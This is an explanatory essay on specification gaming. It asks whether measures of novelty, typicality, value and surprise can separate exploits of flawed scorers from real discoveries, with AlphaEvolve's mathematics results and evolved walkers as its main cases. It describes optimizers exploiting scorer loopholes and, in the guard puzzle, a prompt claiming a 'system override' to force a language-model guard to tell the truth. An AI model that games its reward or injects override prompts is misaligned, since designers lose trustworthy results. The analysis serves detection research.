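# Can measures of novelty and surprise tell exploits from discoveries?

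## What separates an exploit from a discovery, and why measure how unusual a result is?

Programs that search for high-scoring solutions sometimes return results nobody foresaw. Some are discoveries, which are real advances, while others are exploits, which score well only because the scoring rule has a flaw. Measures of novelty and surprise might help people tell the two apart by quantifying how unusual a result is. Researchers developed most of these measures to study computational creativity, that is, when people should call a program's products creative.

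An *optimizer* is a program that searches for high-scoring outputs. It may work by evolution, keeping the better candidates and varying them, or by reinforcement learning, which shifts a program's behaviour towards whatever has earned reward. In some recent systems, a language model rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. The *scorer* is the code or model that scores each output. It stands in for what the designers want, because the designers can't judge several thousand candidates themselves.

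An *exploit* is an output that scores well through a flaw in the scorer or the task setup without doing what the designers wanted. A *discovery* is an output that does what the designers wanted in a way they had not foreseen. Both can score well, and exploits tend to be unforeseen too, because designers usually close the loopholes they foresee, so neither a high score nor surprise separates the two. The difference is whether the output does what the designers wanted, but often their only written record of that is the flawed scorer.

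### Discoveries and exploits from one system

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has produced both exploits and discoveries. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In each round, a language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. A fixed piece of code, usually supplied by the user, then runs each new program and gives it a numerical score, and the high scorers become the starting points for the next round. For most of the problems, the programs themselves searched for mathematical objects. Each had a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and its score was that of the best object it found.

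According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of the 67 problems, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the rest. Some of the improvements are small numerical refinements, such as lowering a constant in its sixth decimal place. Others are new objects, such as an arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous best for the kissing number problem. The kissing number of a space is the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch one central sphere without overlapping.

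The scorer for that problem added up a penalty for every pair of spheres that overlapped. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so the total rarely reaches exactly zero, and Georgiev and colleagues accepted arrangements with a total below roughly 10⁻²⁰. This tolerance was safe because simple mathematical results show that an arrangement so close to correct can be turned into an exactly correct one.

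AlphaEvolve found an exploit in a scorer whose tolerance was backed by no such result. The problem was posed by Paul Erdős, who asked whether some convex polygon has, for every vertex, four other vertices at an equal distance from it. Terence Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the study in which he took part, recounts that the first scorer accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly returned polygons with many points in almost the same place. If four vertices are very close together, any vertex elsewhere is at almost the same distance from all four. With two such clusters, every vertex of the polygon passes the test, but the polygon gives no evidence about Erdős's question.

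The scorer that Georgiev and colleagues describe for this problem first scales the polygon to a standard size. For each vertex, it measures how far the four most nearly equal distances to other vertices are from being equal, then divides this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Bunching the points together shortens that side, which increases the error. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at an equal distance, but none with four. Mathematicians already knew that polygons with three existed.

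### How the mathematicians noticed

The study's clearest account of catching an exploit concerns triangles in graphs. A graph is a set of points with some pairs joined by edges. Its edge density is the share of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which every pair is joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. Razborov had already proved the answer, which is a curve, so this tested whether AlphaEvolve could find it again.

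Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 100 lists of numbers without telling it what the problem was. Each list described a graph, which gave one point on a plot of triangle density against edge density. The scorer joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better scores for smaller areas underneath. The straight lines were a mistake because the true curve, Razborov's, bulges upwards in places. A line between two achievable points can therefore pass beneath the curve, through combinations of densities that no graph has. AlphaEvolve's search settled on points spaced to cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The team realised the scorer was wrong because the resulting area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which should have been impossible.

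The repair rests on an inequality. Write C(ρ) for the lowest possible triangle density at edge density ρ. For any larger edge density ρ′,

C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ).

The left half holds because deleting edges never creates triangles. The right half holds because adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the rise in edge density. From each of the 100 points, the new scorer draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measures the area beneath all of these lines. The inequality ensures that none of the lines can fall below the true curve, so no choice of points can score better than the true curve. With that change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

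Tao describes the same policy for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can slide around a corner in a corridor. The scorer counted only the parts of the sofa that the team could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move, not just at the sampled moments. In both cases, the approximation can still lower a candidate's score but can no longer raise it.

Later projects had the same difficulty. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that without a smooth, carefully shaped score, such searches tend either to stall or to exploit loopholes in the scoring code. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes scores that looked perfect but came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring.

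In the triangle problem, the result was suspect because it contradicted a theorem, but most searches have no such theorem to check against. The kissing number in eleven dimensions does have a proven upper bound, but that bound is 868. If a faulty scorer accepted an invalid arrangement of 600 spheres, the result would contradict no theorem and would look like a major discovery.

A result can also contradict expectations because the expectations were wrong. Another of the 67 problems was to find which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials always true. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew the full set of pairs and ran AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Each polynomial it found could rule out some pairs, and the score rose as the region of remaining pairs shrank. The region did not shrink as far as they expected. When they inspected the polynomials, they saw that they had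 overlooked a consequence of the problem's condition that the polynomial's roots sum to zero. This led them to propose two new inequalities, both of which Tang later proved. The size of the contradiction would not have let them distinguish this mistaken belief from the faulty scorer in the triangle problem, which also produced a result they did not expect.

Some outputs are hard to label as exploits or discoveries because the designers' goals were not precise enough to settle the matter. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle in which it had to write questions for three guards to find the door that hid $110. One guard was truthful, one lied, and the honesty of the third depended on the question. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models made mistakes on the convoluted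 questions. Plainer wording raised the average to $94. The prompt that earned the full $110 announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth from then on. As a solution to the puzzle, this is an exploit because it removes the lying guard. Someone who only wanted code that extracts correct answers from unreliable models might call it a discovery.

### More results than anyone can read

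All of these cases came to light because a person looked closely at a particular output. People check outputs much more slowly than optimizers produce them. A single evolved program in the AlphaEvolve study could try millions of constructions within its time budget, and an experiment could involve thousands of calls to the language model. The scorer discards most of the output, but it keeps exploits along with discoveries, because an exploit by definition scores well.

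Even the surviving results can be too numerous to check one by one. On one family of problems, about small sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve returned so many promising constructions that checking them by hand would have been tedious. The team had a second AI system, Deep Think, derive formulas for their sizes, then compared the formulas with the actual sizes in several cases. When they wanted certainty, they used a third system, AlphaProof, to write a proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians went back to checking by hand. Results are unusually easy to check in mathematics. Someone who evolves robots or trading strategies has no theorem to prove about each result and may have to watch it run.

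A number that says where to look first would therefore be worth having even if it could not say what the reviewer will find there. A number that could also say "exploit" or "discovery" would be worth far more. There are four main candidates:

- *Novelty* is how far an output lies from a set of earlier outputs.
- *Surprise* is either how improbable an observer thought the result was or how far the result moves the observer's beliefs.
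- *Unexpectedness* is the gap between a result and an explicit model of what an observer predicted.
- *Interestingness* is a score meant to predict which results people would find worth their attention.

None of these definitions mentions what the designers wanted, which is the main reason to doubt that any of the measures can tell exploits from discoveries. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs had astonished them. It defines surprise broadly, as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and notes that surprise is subjective to the experimenter. Two of its four categories consist largely of exploits, in which evolution took advantage of badly specified scoring rules or of bugs in software or hardware. The other two contain solutions that went beyond what the experimenters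 thought possible or that resembled ones found in nature, but all 32 outcomes count as surprises under the paper's definition.

### Three walkers

In one of the best-known of these stories, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. He hoped they would push themselves along with limbs or slither, and he scored each one on its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and when the simulation started they fell over, which turned the energy stored in their height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation, so that it had spent this energy before he began scoring its movement.

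Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jump, and his scoring method had a loophole both before and after he revised it. The first version rewarded the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity, and it sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some of the new creatures improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold. According to Lehman and colleagues, the reason became clear only from watching them. Each creature was a heavy head on a long thin pole, and its foot swung into the air as it toppled head first.

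A simplified version of Sims's experiment is a convenient test for any measure of unusualness. Suppose an optimizer evolves simulated walkers, and each body's score is the distance from the starting line to its farthest part after ten seconds. The designers want bodies that carry themselves along. Ordinary walkers reach 10 m. One output is a tall tower that falls over, and its top lands 18 m away. Another is a walker that also reaches 18 m, using a skipping gait nobody had thought of.

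The tower is an exploit and the skipping walker is a discovery. Both score 8 m beyond any ordinary walker, and neither resembles the rest of the population. Anyone who watched them could tell within seconds which was which. But if they were among thousands of walkers that nobody had time to watch, a reviewer would have only the score and whatever information a measure of unusualness adds.

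## Can ratings of typicality and value tell exploits from discoveries?

The falling tower and the skipping walker are about equally unusual, so a measure needs something besides unusualness to separate them. The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie's criteria for judging whether a program has behaved creatively combine a rating of how typical an output is with a rating of how good it is. Several of them reward outputs that are both untypical and good, which is close to a description of a discovery. Ritchie proposed 14 criteria in *Assessing Creativity* (2001), then repaired two of them and added four more in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007).

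### Two ratings and an inspiring set

The framework begins with a set of *basic items*, all the things a program could output. For a program that writes jokes, they might be all finite sequences of words and punctuation marks, most of which are gibberish. Each item x gets two ratings between 0 and 1. Its *typicality*, typ(x), is how clearly it belongs to the intended kind of thing, and its *value*, val(x), is how good it is of its kind.

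Ritchie expected people to supply both ratings. When researchers tested JAPE, a program that produces punning riddles, they asked judges whether each item was a joke and how funny it was, which correspond to typ and val. Ritchie thought the first kind of question was necessary for programs because they often failed to produce the right kind of thing at all. Critics seldom need to ask it about human poetry.

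The *inspiring set*, I, contains the known examples that guided the program's construction, such as poems its designer had in mind or a database it draws on. The *result set*, R, contains what the program produced. Ritchie did not rate novelty separately. In his framework, an item can be new because it has low typicality, meaning it is unlike the rest of its genre, or because it is absent from I, meaning the program did not just copy an example.

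### The eighteen criteria

Each criterion is an average or a proportion that has to exceed some threshold. The assessor also chooses how high typ must be for an item to count as typical, how low for it to count as untypical, and how high val must be for it to count as valued. Ritchie grouped the criteria by what they test:

- Criteria 1, 2 and 9 test basic success: whether the results are typical, and how much of the inspiring set the program reproduces.
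- Criteria 3 and 4 test value regardless of typicality.
- Criterion 5 is the share of typical results that are valued, which Ritchie calls conventional skill.
- Criteria 6, 7 and 8a test unconventional skill, meaning results that are untypical but valued.
- Criterion 10a is the share of results that are not in the inspiring set.
- Criteria 11 to 18 apply similar tests to the results outside the inspiring set.

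Criteria 6, 7, 8a, 10a and 18 are the most directly relevant to discoveries. U is the set of untypical results, W is the set of valued results, and N is the set of results that are not in I. Vertical bars mean the number of items in a set, and ∩ means the items that two sets share.

- Criterion 6: |U ∩ W| / |R|
- Criterion 7: |U ∩ W| / |U|
- Criterion 8a: |U ∩ W| / |W|
- Criterion 10a: 1 − |I ∩ R| / |R|
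- Criterion 18: |U ∩ W ∩ N| / |N|

### Ten walkers

Suppose the walker experiment returns ten bodies: six ordinary walkers, two towers and two skippers. Three of the ordinary walkers are copies of designs in the inspiring set. A judge gives the ordinary walkers a typicality of 0.9 and the other four bodies 0.2. Value is the scorer's distance divided by 20 m, which gives the ordinary walkers 0.5 and the towers and skippers 0.9. A body counts as "untypical" if its typicality is at most 0.3, and as "valued" if its value is at least 0.8.

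The four untypical bodies are also the four valued ones, so criterion 6 gives 4/10 and criterion 7 gives 4/4. The towers contribute as much as the skippers. Suppose the designers watch all ten bodies and rate their value themselves. Their ratings match the scorer's except for the towers, which they give 0.1.

| Criterion | Value from the scorer | Value from the designers |
|---|---|---|
| 6: untypical and valued, among all results | 4/10 | 2/10 |
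| 7: valued, among untypical results | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| 8a: untypical, among valued results | 4/4 | 2/2 |
| 10a: results not in the inspiring set | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| 18: untypical and valued, among new results | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The typicality ratings and the inspiring set are the same in both columns, so only the value ratings can separate exploits from discoveries. Criterion 10a doesn't use value, so it can't change. Criterion 8a uses value but still equals 1, because the towers drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. These proportions also don't identify which bodies are exploits. For that, a reviewer would need the list of untypical, valued bodies behind them. That list includes both towers and skippers under the scorer's values and only skippers under the designers' values, but the designers had to watch every body to produce theirs.

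The typicality rating could instead separate exploits from discoveries if the judge interpreted it differently. Ritchie's definition covers both membership of the intended class and conformity to its norms, and a skipping walker belongs to the class but breaks its norms. A judge who considers only whether a body carries itself along might give the skippers 0.8 and the towers 0.05. Criterion 6 is meant to reward original successes, but if value still comes from the scorer, it is now 2/10 and counts only the two towers, which are exploits. Criterion 5 would work better. If "typical" means at least 0.7, eight bodies are typical, and the two valued ones among them are the skippers. But this works only because the judge has used the designers' intention to rate typicality.

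There is a good case for using typicality as a test that an output must pass before its novelty counts. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) recommends checking that a system's output suits its domain before measuring novelty. It cites a study in which people found random statements more surprising than statements written by people or programs, although the random ones did badly on every other criterion.

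In his 2001 paper, Ritchie also considered outputs that start a new genre, as early Cubist paintings did. Such outputs would be untypical on the old scale, highly valued, and typical on some new scale. The skipping gait might qualify if later designers came to see skipping as a normal way to walk. But Ritchie left the new scale undefined, and someone could just as easily write a scale on which toppling towers are typical.

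Experiments with real programs confirm how much the results depend on how value is rated. Ritchie reviews a study of Dupond, a program that paraphrases sentences by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms. The researchers measured value first by whether judges thought a paraphrase kept the original meaning, and then by whether they found it easier to understand. For one version of the program, with the same sentences and typicality ratings, criterion 6 was 0.3 when value meant keeping the meaning and 0.025 when it meant being easier to understand.

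The results also depend on the thresholds. Pablo Gervás applied the original criteria to 168 stanzas by WASP, his program for writing Spanish verse. With every threshold at 0.7, 12% of the untypical stanzas counted as valuable. Lowering the value threshold to 0.3 raised that figure to 45%, while setting every threshold at 0.5 reduced it to zero. He suggested that assessors might need to fix the thresholds beforehand to suit the domain or the aims of the system.

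### Where the value ratings come from

Ritchie deliberately did not specify how assessors should arrive at value ratings. Judgements of quality are often personal, especially in the arts, so he treated a pair of ratings as one judge's viewpoint. Someone with different tastes could supply another pair and apply the same formulas. Jordanous, Allington and Dueck (2014), in *Using online networks to analyse the value of electronic music*, find this approach understandable because usefulness differs between domains. An assessor must know the domain well or have access to experts to recognise usefulness.

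This freedom also lets an assessor use the scorer as the value rating, and the evaluators of a program called Divago did something very similar. Divago blends known concepts, such as a horse and a bird, to meet a stated goal, such as something that flies and can serve as transport. It uses an evolutionary search to find the blends that fit best. The evaluators applied Ritchie's criteria with val set to the same measure of fit that guided the search. In an experiment on inventing creatures, the outputs had an average value of 1.0, the maximum, and criterion 7 was also 1.0.

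Ritchie accepted that his definitions permitted this, but he thought it changed the nature of the exercise. Divago now resembled a program that designs chips or school timetables, where complete success has an exact definition, rather than one whose target is a vague human idea of a good concept. He doubted that his elaborate criteria suited such programs. He also objected that assessors who keep the formulas but change what the ratings mean hide what they are measuring. Most optimizers also work to an exact definition of success, with the added difficulty that the definition may be wrong.

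*Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes a similar connection for reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a program that takes actions and receives rewards. The paper keeps typicality separate from value and matches the evaluation of an output to the program's reward or to its estimate of future reward. It leaves open whether the reward captures value, novelty or surprise. An exploit of a flaw in the reward gets a high evaluation under this scheme, as the towers do.

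Independent ratings avoid the problem, but they require human attention, and a measure was desirable because that attention is scarce. Lamb and colleagues report that Anna Jordanous, who studies how to evaluate creative programs, found Ritchie's criteria cumbersome because people had to rate so many outputs. A language model could rate them with less human effort. However, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that language models judged creativity inconsistently when the prompt changed slightly and were biased towards particular labels.

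### Judging the output or the process

Ritchie's other contentious choice was to exclude a program's inner workings as evidence of creativity. He argued that people usually judge human creativity by the works, since they can't observe the thoughts behind them, and he wanted the same standard for machines. He also wanted to find out which mechanisms lead to creative results, and experiments couldn't answer that question if the definition of creativity already required a certain mechanism.

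The philosopher Margaret Boden took the contrary view. She argued that true creativity transforms a conceptual space, roughly the range of possibilities that a style or way of thinking allows, and that a program counts as creative only if its own processing carries out the transformation. Ritchie replied that this set a higher bar for computers than for people, whom we usually have to judge by their works alone. He later raised the problem of a program whose internal process passes the test but whose outputs suggest that it isn't creative.

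Simon Colton argued that process matters, using a thought experiment that Jordanous recounts in *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*. Two paintings of dots are almost identical, but the artist placed the dots at random in one and used their positions to represent friendships in the other. Colton argued that buyers would prefer the painting about friendships. Jordanous questions whether the example concerns creativity or only appeal. She also notes that Ritchie conceded in 2008 that a system's mechanisms can matter in more theoretical research.

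To identify exploits, a judge needs to distinguish the process that produced an output from how the output behaves. Evolution produced both the towers and the skippers by variation and selection, so a record of those steps may not reveal which bodies are exploits. Boden's test would not obviously help, because falling over departs from the rules of walking at least as radically as skipping does. The way the tower covers the distance, by falling over, shows that it is an exploit. Ritchie excludes inner workings, but a judge can still watch the tower fall, because the fall is part of the output's behaviour. With inner workings excluded, though, a judge who sees only a body plan and a distance may miss the decisive evidence.

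### RASTER, an exploit of the criteria

Ventura's *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* (2008) describes an imaginary program that satisfies Ritchie's criteria by almost blind search. The program, RASTER, is supposed to make black-and-white images of recognisable scenes. It fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels at random, picks a random picture from the web, converts it to black and white, and measures how much the two differ. If they differ too much, it starts again with a new grid and a new picture. There are 2¹⁵⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible grids, so RASTER would take absurdly long to finish, but anything it returned would look like a real picture.

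Ventura used one rating, recognisability, for both typicality and value, and he gave RASTER no inspiring set. This made most of the 18 criteria redundant or undefined, and he considered only three applicable: the average value of the results (criterion 3), the share that are valued (criterion 4) and the share not in the inspiring set (criterion 10a). As the permitted difference from the web picture shrinks towards zero, RASTER's score on each approaches or equals 1, the maximum, even though Ventura thought RASTER plainly uncreative.

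A second imaginary program, iRASTER, alters and recombines a set of example images, which should be much faster. These examples serve as its inspiring set, so the number of applicable criteria rises to seven. iRASTER satisfies six of them and fails only criterion 9, which rewards reproducing the examples.

If we treat the applicable criteria as the scorer, RASTER is an exploit, because it gets a perfect result without doing what anyone who wanted creative images had in mind. Part of the flaw is that a program with no inspiring set passes criterion 10a automatically, since it has no set to copy from. Ventura argued that the web pictures do not belong in RASTER's inspiring set because they do not guide the search. Even if they did belong, criterion 10a counts only exact copies, so changing one pixel would make an image count as new.

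Ritchie had already identified this weakness in how he handled similarity. He suggested measuring the distance between items and treating anything close enough to the inspiring set as a repetition. That could catch RASTER's near-copies if the web pictures were in the set, but not the towers, which are as far from known walkers as the skippers are.

Lamb and colleagues draw a narrower lesson from RASTER. They argue that Ventura disabled many of the criteria by making typicality and value identical and omitting the inspiring set, so the framework may still have some use when those criteria apply. For example, criteria 6, 7, 8 and 18 measure results that are untypical but valued. All four are zero for RASTER, because an image can't have low typicality and high value when the two ratings are the same. But the ten walkers show that exploits can still get through with separate ratings if value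 comes from a faulty scorer.

Ventura proposed two repairs. One was to require variety, measured as the share of the criteria that a program satisfies. He recognised that the outcome depends on which criteria count, because RASTER satisfies three out of three if only the applicable criteria are counted. The other was to require efficiency. If D is the set of discarded attempts, a nineteenth criterion could be the number of results in R divided by the number of items in R and D together.

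The efficiency criterion would rule out RASTER, but it doesn't reliably detect exploits, because they can be easier to find than genuine solutions. On Erdős's polygon problem, AlphaEvolve quickly found an exploit but never found a genuine solution, so a measure of efficiency would have favoured the exploit.

None of this refutes Ritchie's own position, as Ventura acknowledged. Ritchie never offered the criteria as a definition of creativity. In 2001, he called them a first draft of a general catalogue of relevant factors and noted that his framework could not distinguish random generation from any other method. In 2007, he complained that researchers were treating the 14 original criteria as a checklist of equal items, although some reward typicality and others reward atypicality. He wanted assessors to select, combine and weight criteria for their own purposes. Someone looking for discoveries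 might well choose criteria 6 and 18, but would still need a trustworthy value rating.

### Did the designer plant the result?

Judging only a program's outputs also ignores how much of a result the designer built in. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, called this *fine-tuning* and tried to measure it. Their method is to remove some of a program's input knowledge, such as a rule or a piece of data, and see which valued outputs disappear.

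Let K′ be the knowledge removed and D the set of valued outputs lost as a result. Some of the lost outputs may be in the inspiring set, which makes them reinventions. The others are new. The measure is

ft(K′) = (number of reinventions in D) / (number of new outputs in D).

A result above 1 means that this knowledge contributes more reinventions than new valued outputs. If it contributes reinventions but no new valued outputs, the ratio would divide by zero, so Colton and colleagues call the knowledge fine-tuned. They also propose measuring a whole program by the share of its knowledge that belongs to some fine-tuned part, and by the highest value of ft for any part. Both measures count only parts from which nothing could be left out without changing D.

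Colton and colleagues' main example was AM, a program from the 1970s that started with set theory and appeared to discover numbers for itself. Critics had found that this step depended on carefully crafted knowledge. Colton and colleagues did not calculate ft for that knowledge, but concluded that it would be particularly high. They contrasted AM with HR, Colton's program for forming mathematical concepts. One of HR's rules came from an idea about groups, but the same rule led HR to reinvent square numbers in number theory. All of HR's rules helped to form concepts that were new to its developers.

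Fine-tuning is nearly the opposite of the fault in an exploit. The designers foresaw a planted result, and it may be just what they wanted. An exploit is unforeseen and typically outside the inspiring set, so it can make a program look less fine-tuned. Suppose that removing a rule for growing taller bodies eliminates the two towers and nothing else. If value comes from the scorer, the rule contributed two new valued outputs and no reinventions, so ft is 0, the lowest possible. If value comes from the designers' ratings instead, the towers were never valued outputs, so removing the rule loses nothing of value.

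### Later use of the criteria

Researchers have continued to apply the criteria, though Lamb and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the criteria had fallen out of favour. *Towards Automation of Creativity* (2019) applied them to a program that composes music from a theme, with that single theme as the inspiring set. None of the outputs reproduced the theme, so one criterion came out as zero and another, the original criterion 10, came out as infinity because it involved dividing by zero. Ritchie had replaced criterion 10 with criterion 10a in 2007.

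Jordanous (2014), in *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, compared Ritchie's criteria with four other ways of evaluating creative programs. She applied all five to systems that improvise music and showed the results to people who build such systems. Two of them ranked the methods, and one put Ritchie's criteria first while the other put them third. Two rankings are too few to settle which method is best, but their comments and Jordanous's own analysis showed that the criteria's 18 yes-or-no answers were hard to interpret and that the criteria used no evidence beyond the outputs. Both problems would affect a reviewer trying to tell whether a high score is genuine.

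Machine learning makes the inspiring set easier to define in one respect, because a program's training data can serve as the set. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the set this way but adds that choosing the thresholds is still not trivial. For a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, even checking whether an output is in the set could be difficult. If the output were not in the set, that would show only that the model had not copied it, so a newly invented exploit would pass the check.

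Yang and Tuzhilin (2026) return to the search for a general formula in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*. They argue that the field still lacks a well-founded formal definition of creativity that works across art, science and games. Their own formula combines newness, value and surprise, and they report that it captured creative patterns in chess moves and in paintings by Picasso, Renoir and others. The formula is general, but the measures of its three components have to suit each domain. Anyone who applied it to the walkers would therefore still need a measure of value that rates the towers low.

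## Can Bayesian surprise tell exploits from discoveries?

A measure of surprise compares what happened with what an observer expected, without requiring anyone to rate how good the output is. Designers always expect something of their experiments, so there is always something to compare with. *Shannon surprise* measures how improbable an outcome was, and *Bayesian surprise* measures how much it changed the observer's beliefs.

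The Shannon surprise of a result D is

S(D) = −log₂ P(D),

where P(D) is the probability that the observer gave to D beforehand. The base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. A result with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and a result with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. Linguists call the same quantity surprisal. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, review evidence that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal.

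Bayesian surprise requires a fuller description of the observer. Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, describe an observer who holds several hypotheses about the world and gives each one a probability. Call a hypothesis M and its earlier probability P(M). When the result arrives, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) P(M) / P(D).

Here P(D | M), the *likelihood*, is how probable the result would be if M were true. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones:

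BS(D) = Σ P(M | D) log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The logarithm shows how far each hypothesis rose or fell, and Itti and Baldi call a doubling one "wow". The formula averages these changes, with the most weight on the hypotheses that the observer now finds most probable. If no belief changes, the total is zero.

### Television static

Suppose someone turns on a television, expecting one of the usual channels, and sees static, a random pattern of black and white dots. Zarcone and colleagues use this example, which comes from Itti and Baldi (2009). The first frame is surprising by both measures, because the viewer did not expect static and now believes that something is wrong with the television. Shannon surprise stays high in later frames because nobody can predict the dots. But Bayesian surprise falls to almost nothing, because the viewer has already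 concluded that the screen is showing static.

Shannon surprise can be far larger than Bayesian surprise, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a television screen has 640 by 480 dots and each is equally likely to be black or white, every frame of static carries at least 307,200 bits of Shannon surprise, even for a viewer who is certain that static is coming. A viewer who gave static a probability of 1 in 1,000 before turning on the television becomes practically certain of it after the first frame, which is a Bayesian surprise of about 10 bits. The second frame adds almost no Bayesian surprise.

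*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) shows that Shannon surprise equals Bayesian surprise plus a remainder, which is how improbable the exact data still are, on average, under the observer's updated beliefs. For the first frame of static, 10 bits are Bayesian surprise and the other 307,200 are the remainder.

An outlier need not be informative. Itti and Baldi consider data that are very improbable under each of two rival hypotheses. An outlier detector would flag the data, but they carry very little Bayesian surprise because they do not help the observer choose between the hypotheses.

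Itti and Baldi also tested whether surprise predicts where people look. Eight people watched video clips while a camera tracked their eyes, and a program calculated surprise across the screen from simple features such as colour and motion. Of 10,192 shifts of gaze, 72% went to places that were more surprising than average. The figure was 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at simultaneously. This is good evidence that surprise attracts attention, which is part of what a reviewer with thousands of outputs needs, but it doesn't show whether what attracts attention is good or bad.

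### The noisy TV problem

Some reinforcement-learning agents receive a reward for meeting the unexpected, to encourage them to explore. Early designs rewarded prediction error, the gap between what the agent predicted and what it observed. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe the difficulty this causes in random environments, known as the *noisy TV problem*. An agent in a maze that comes across a television showing static can stop exploring and watch it indefinitely, because its predictions never improve and the reward never runs out. Watching the static exploits the curiosity reward, since it earns reward without teaching the agent anything.

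One remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the rate at which prediction errors fall, rather than the errors themselves. Errors in predicting static don't fall, so an agent gets no reward for watching it. Other designs reward the information an agent expects to gain, and some measures of interestingness use a related idea, compression progress. But progress can be hard to estimate. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, a system in which a language model revises written hypotheses about its environment. Rewarding plain prediction error worked best there, and rewarding learning progress did worse because of estimation problems.

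A reviewer who ranked walkers by Shannon surprise could have the same trouble as the agent in the maze. Bodies that thrash at random would rank near the top, because nobody can predict their exact movements. Bayesian surprise would move them down if the thrashing favoured none of the reviewer's hypotheses. Towers and skippers are harder cases because both change what the reviewer believes.

### The tower and the skipper

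Suppose an observer considers three hypotheses about the walker experiment: there are only ordinary gaits, a better gait exists, or the scorer has a flaw. For simplicity, exactly one is true. The observer gives them prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

The observer then sees a recording of the tower's motion. Such a recording would be improbable if there were only ordinary gaits or if there were a better gait, so its likelihood is 0.01 under both. A body that topples for distance is just what a flawed scorer might reward, so the likelihood under the third explanation is 0.5. The overall probability of the recording is

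P(D) = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345.

The Shannon surprise is therefore 4.86 bits. Bayes' theorem changes the three probabilities to about 0.26, 0.01 and 0.72, and the Bayesian surprise is 2.30 bits.

For the skipper's recording, the last two likelihoods are swapped. The observer now gives a better gait a probability of 0.72 and a flaw 0.01, but both surprise values are unchanged. The table adds two cases. In one, the observer learns only that a body scored 18 m, which a better gait and a flaw would explain equally well. In the other, a body twitches in a pattern that is equally improbable under all three explanations.

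| Evidence | Likelihoods | New probabilities: ordinary, better gait, flaw | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower's motion | 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | 0.26, 0.01, 0.72 | 4.86 bits | 2.30 bits |
| Skipper's motion | 0.01, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.26, 0.72, 0.01 | 4.86 bits | 2.30 bits |
| Distance of 18 m only | 0.01, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.42, 0.42 | 4.08 bits | 2.22 bits |
| Random twitching | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

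Bayesian surprise correctly gives a low score to the twitching, which has the highest Shannon surprise of the four. It can't separate the tower from the skipper, because the formula averages over the hypotheses and the result doesn't show which ones became more likely. The separate changes do show this. After the tower's recording, the flaw gains 3.86 wows while the other two explanations each lose 1.79. But an observer who has these figures also has the new probabilities and can see from them that a flaw is now the most likely explanation, so the total surprise adds nothing to the diagnosis.

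The two totals match because the observer began with equal probabilities for a better gait and a flaw. With unequal priors they would differ, but the difference would not reliably indicate an exploit. Suppose the observer has met many faulty scorers and starts with a probability of 0.20 for a flaw and 0.75 for ordinary gaits. The tower's Bayesian surprise falls to 1.79 bits, while the skipper's stays at 2.30. If the observer instead trusts the scorer and starts with only 0.001 for a flaw and 0.949 for ordinary gaits, the tower's surprise falls further, to 0.20 bits, because one recording is not enough to overcome the observer's confidence. A low value could mean either that the observer expected a flaw or that they had barely considered one.

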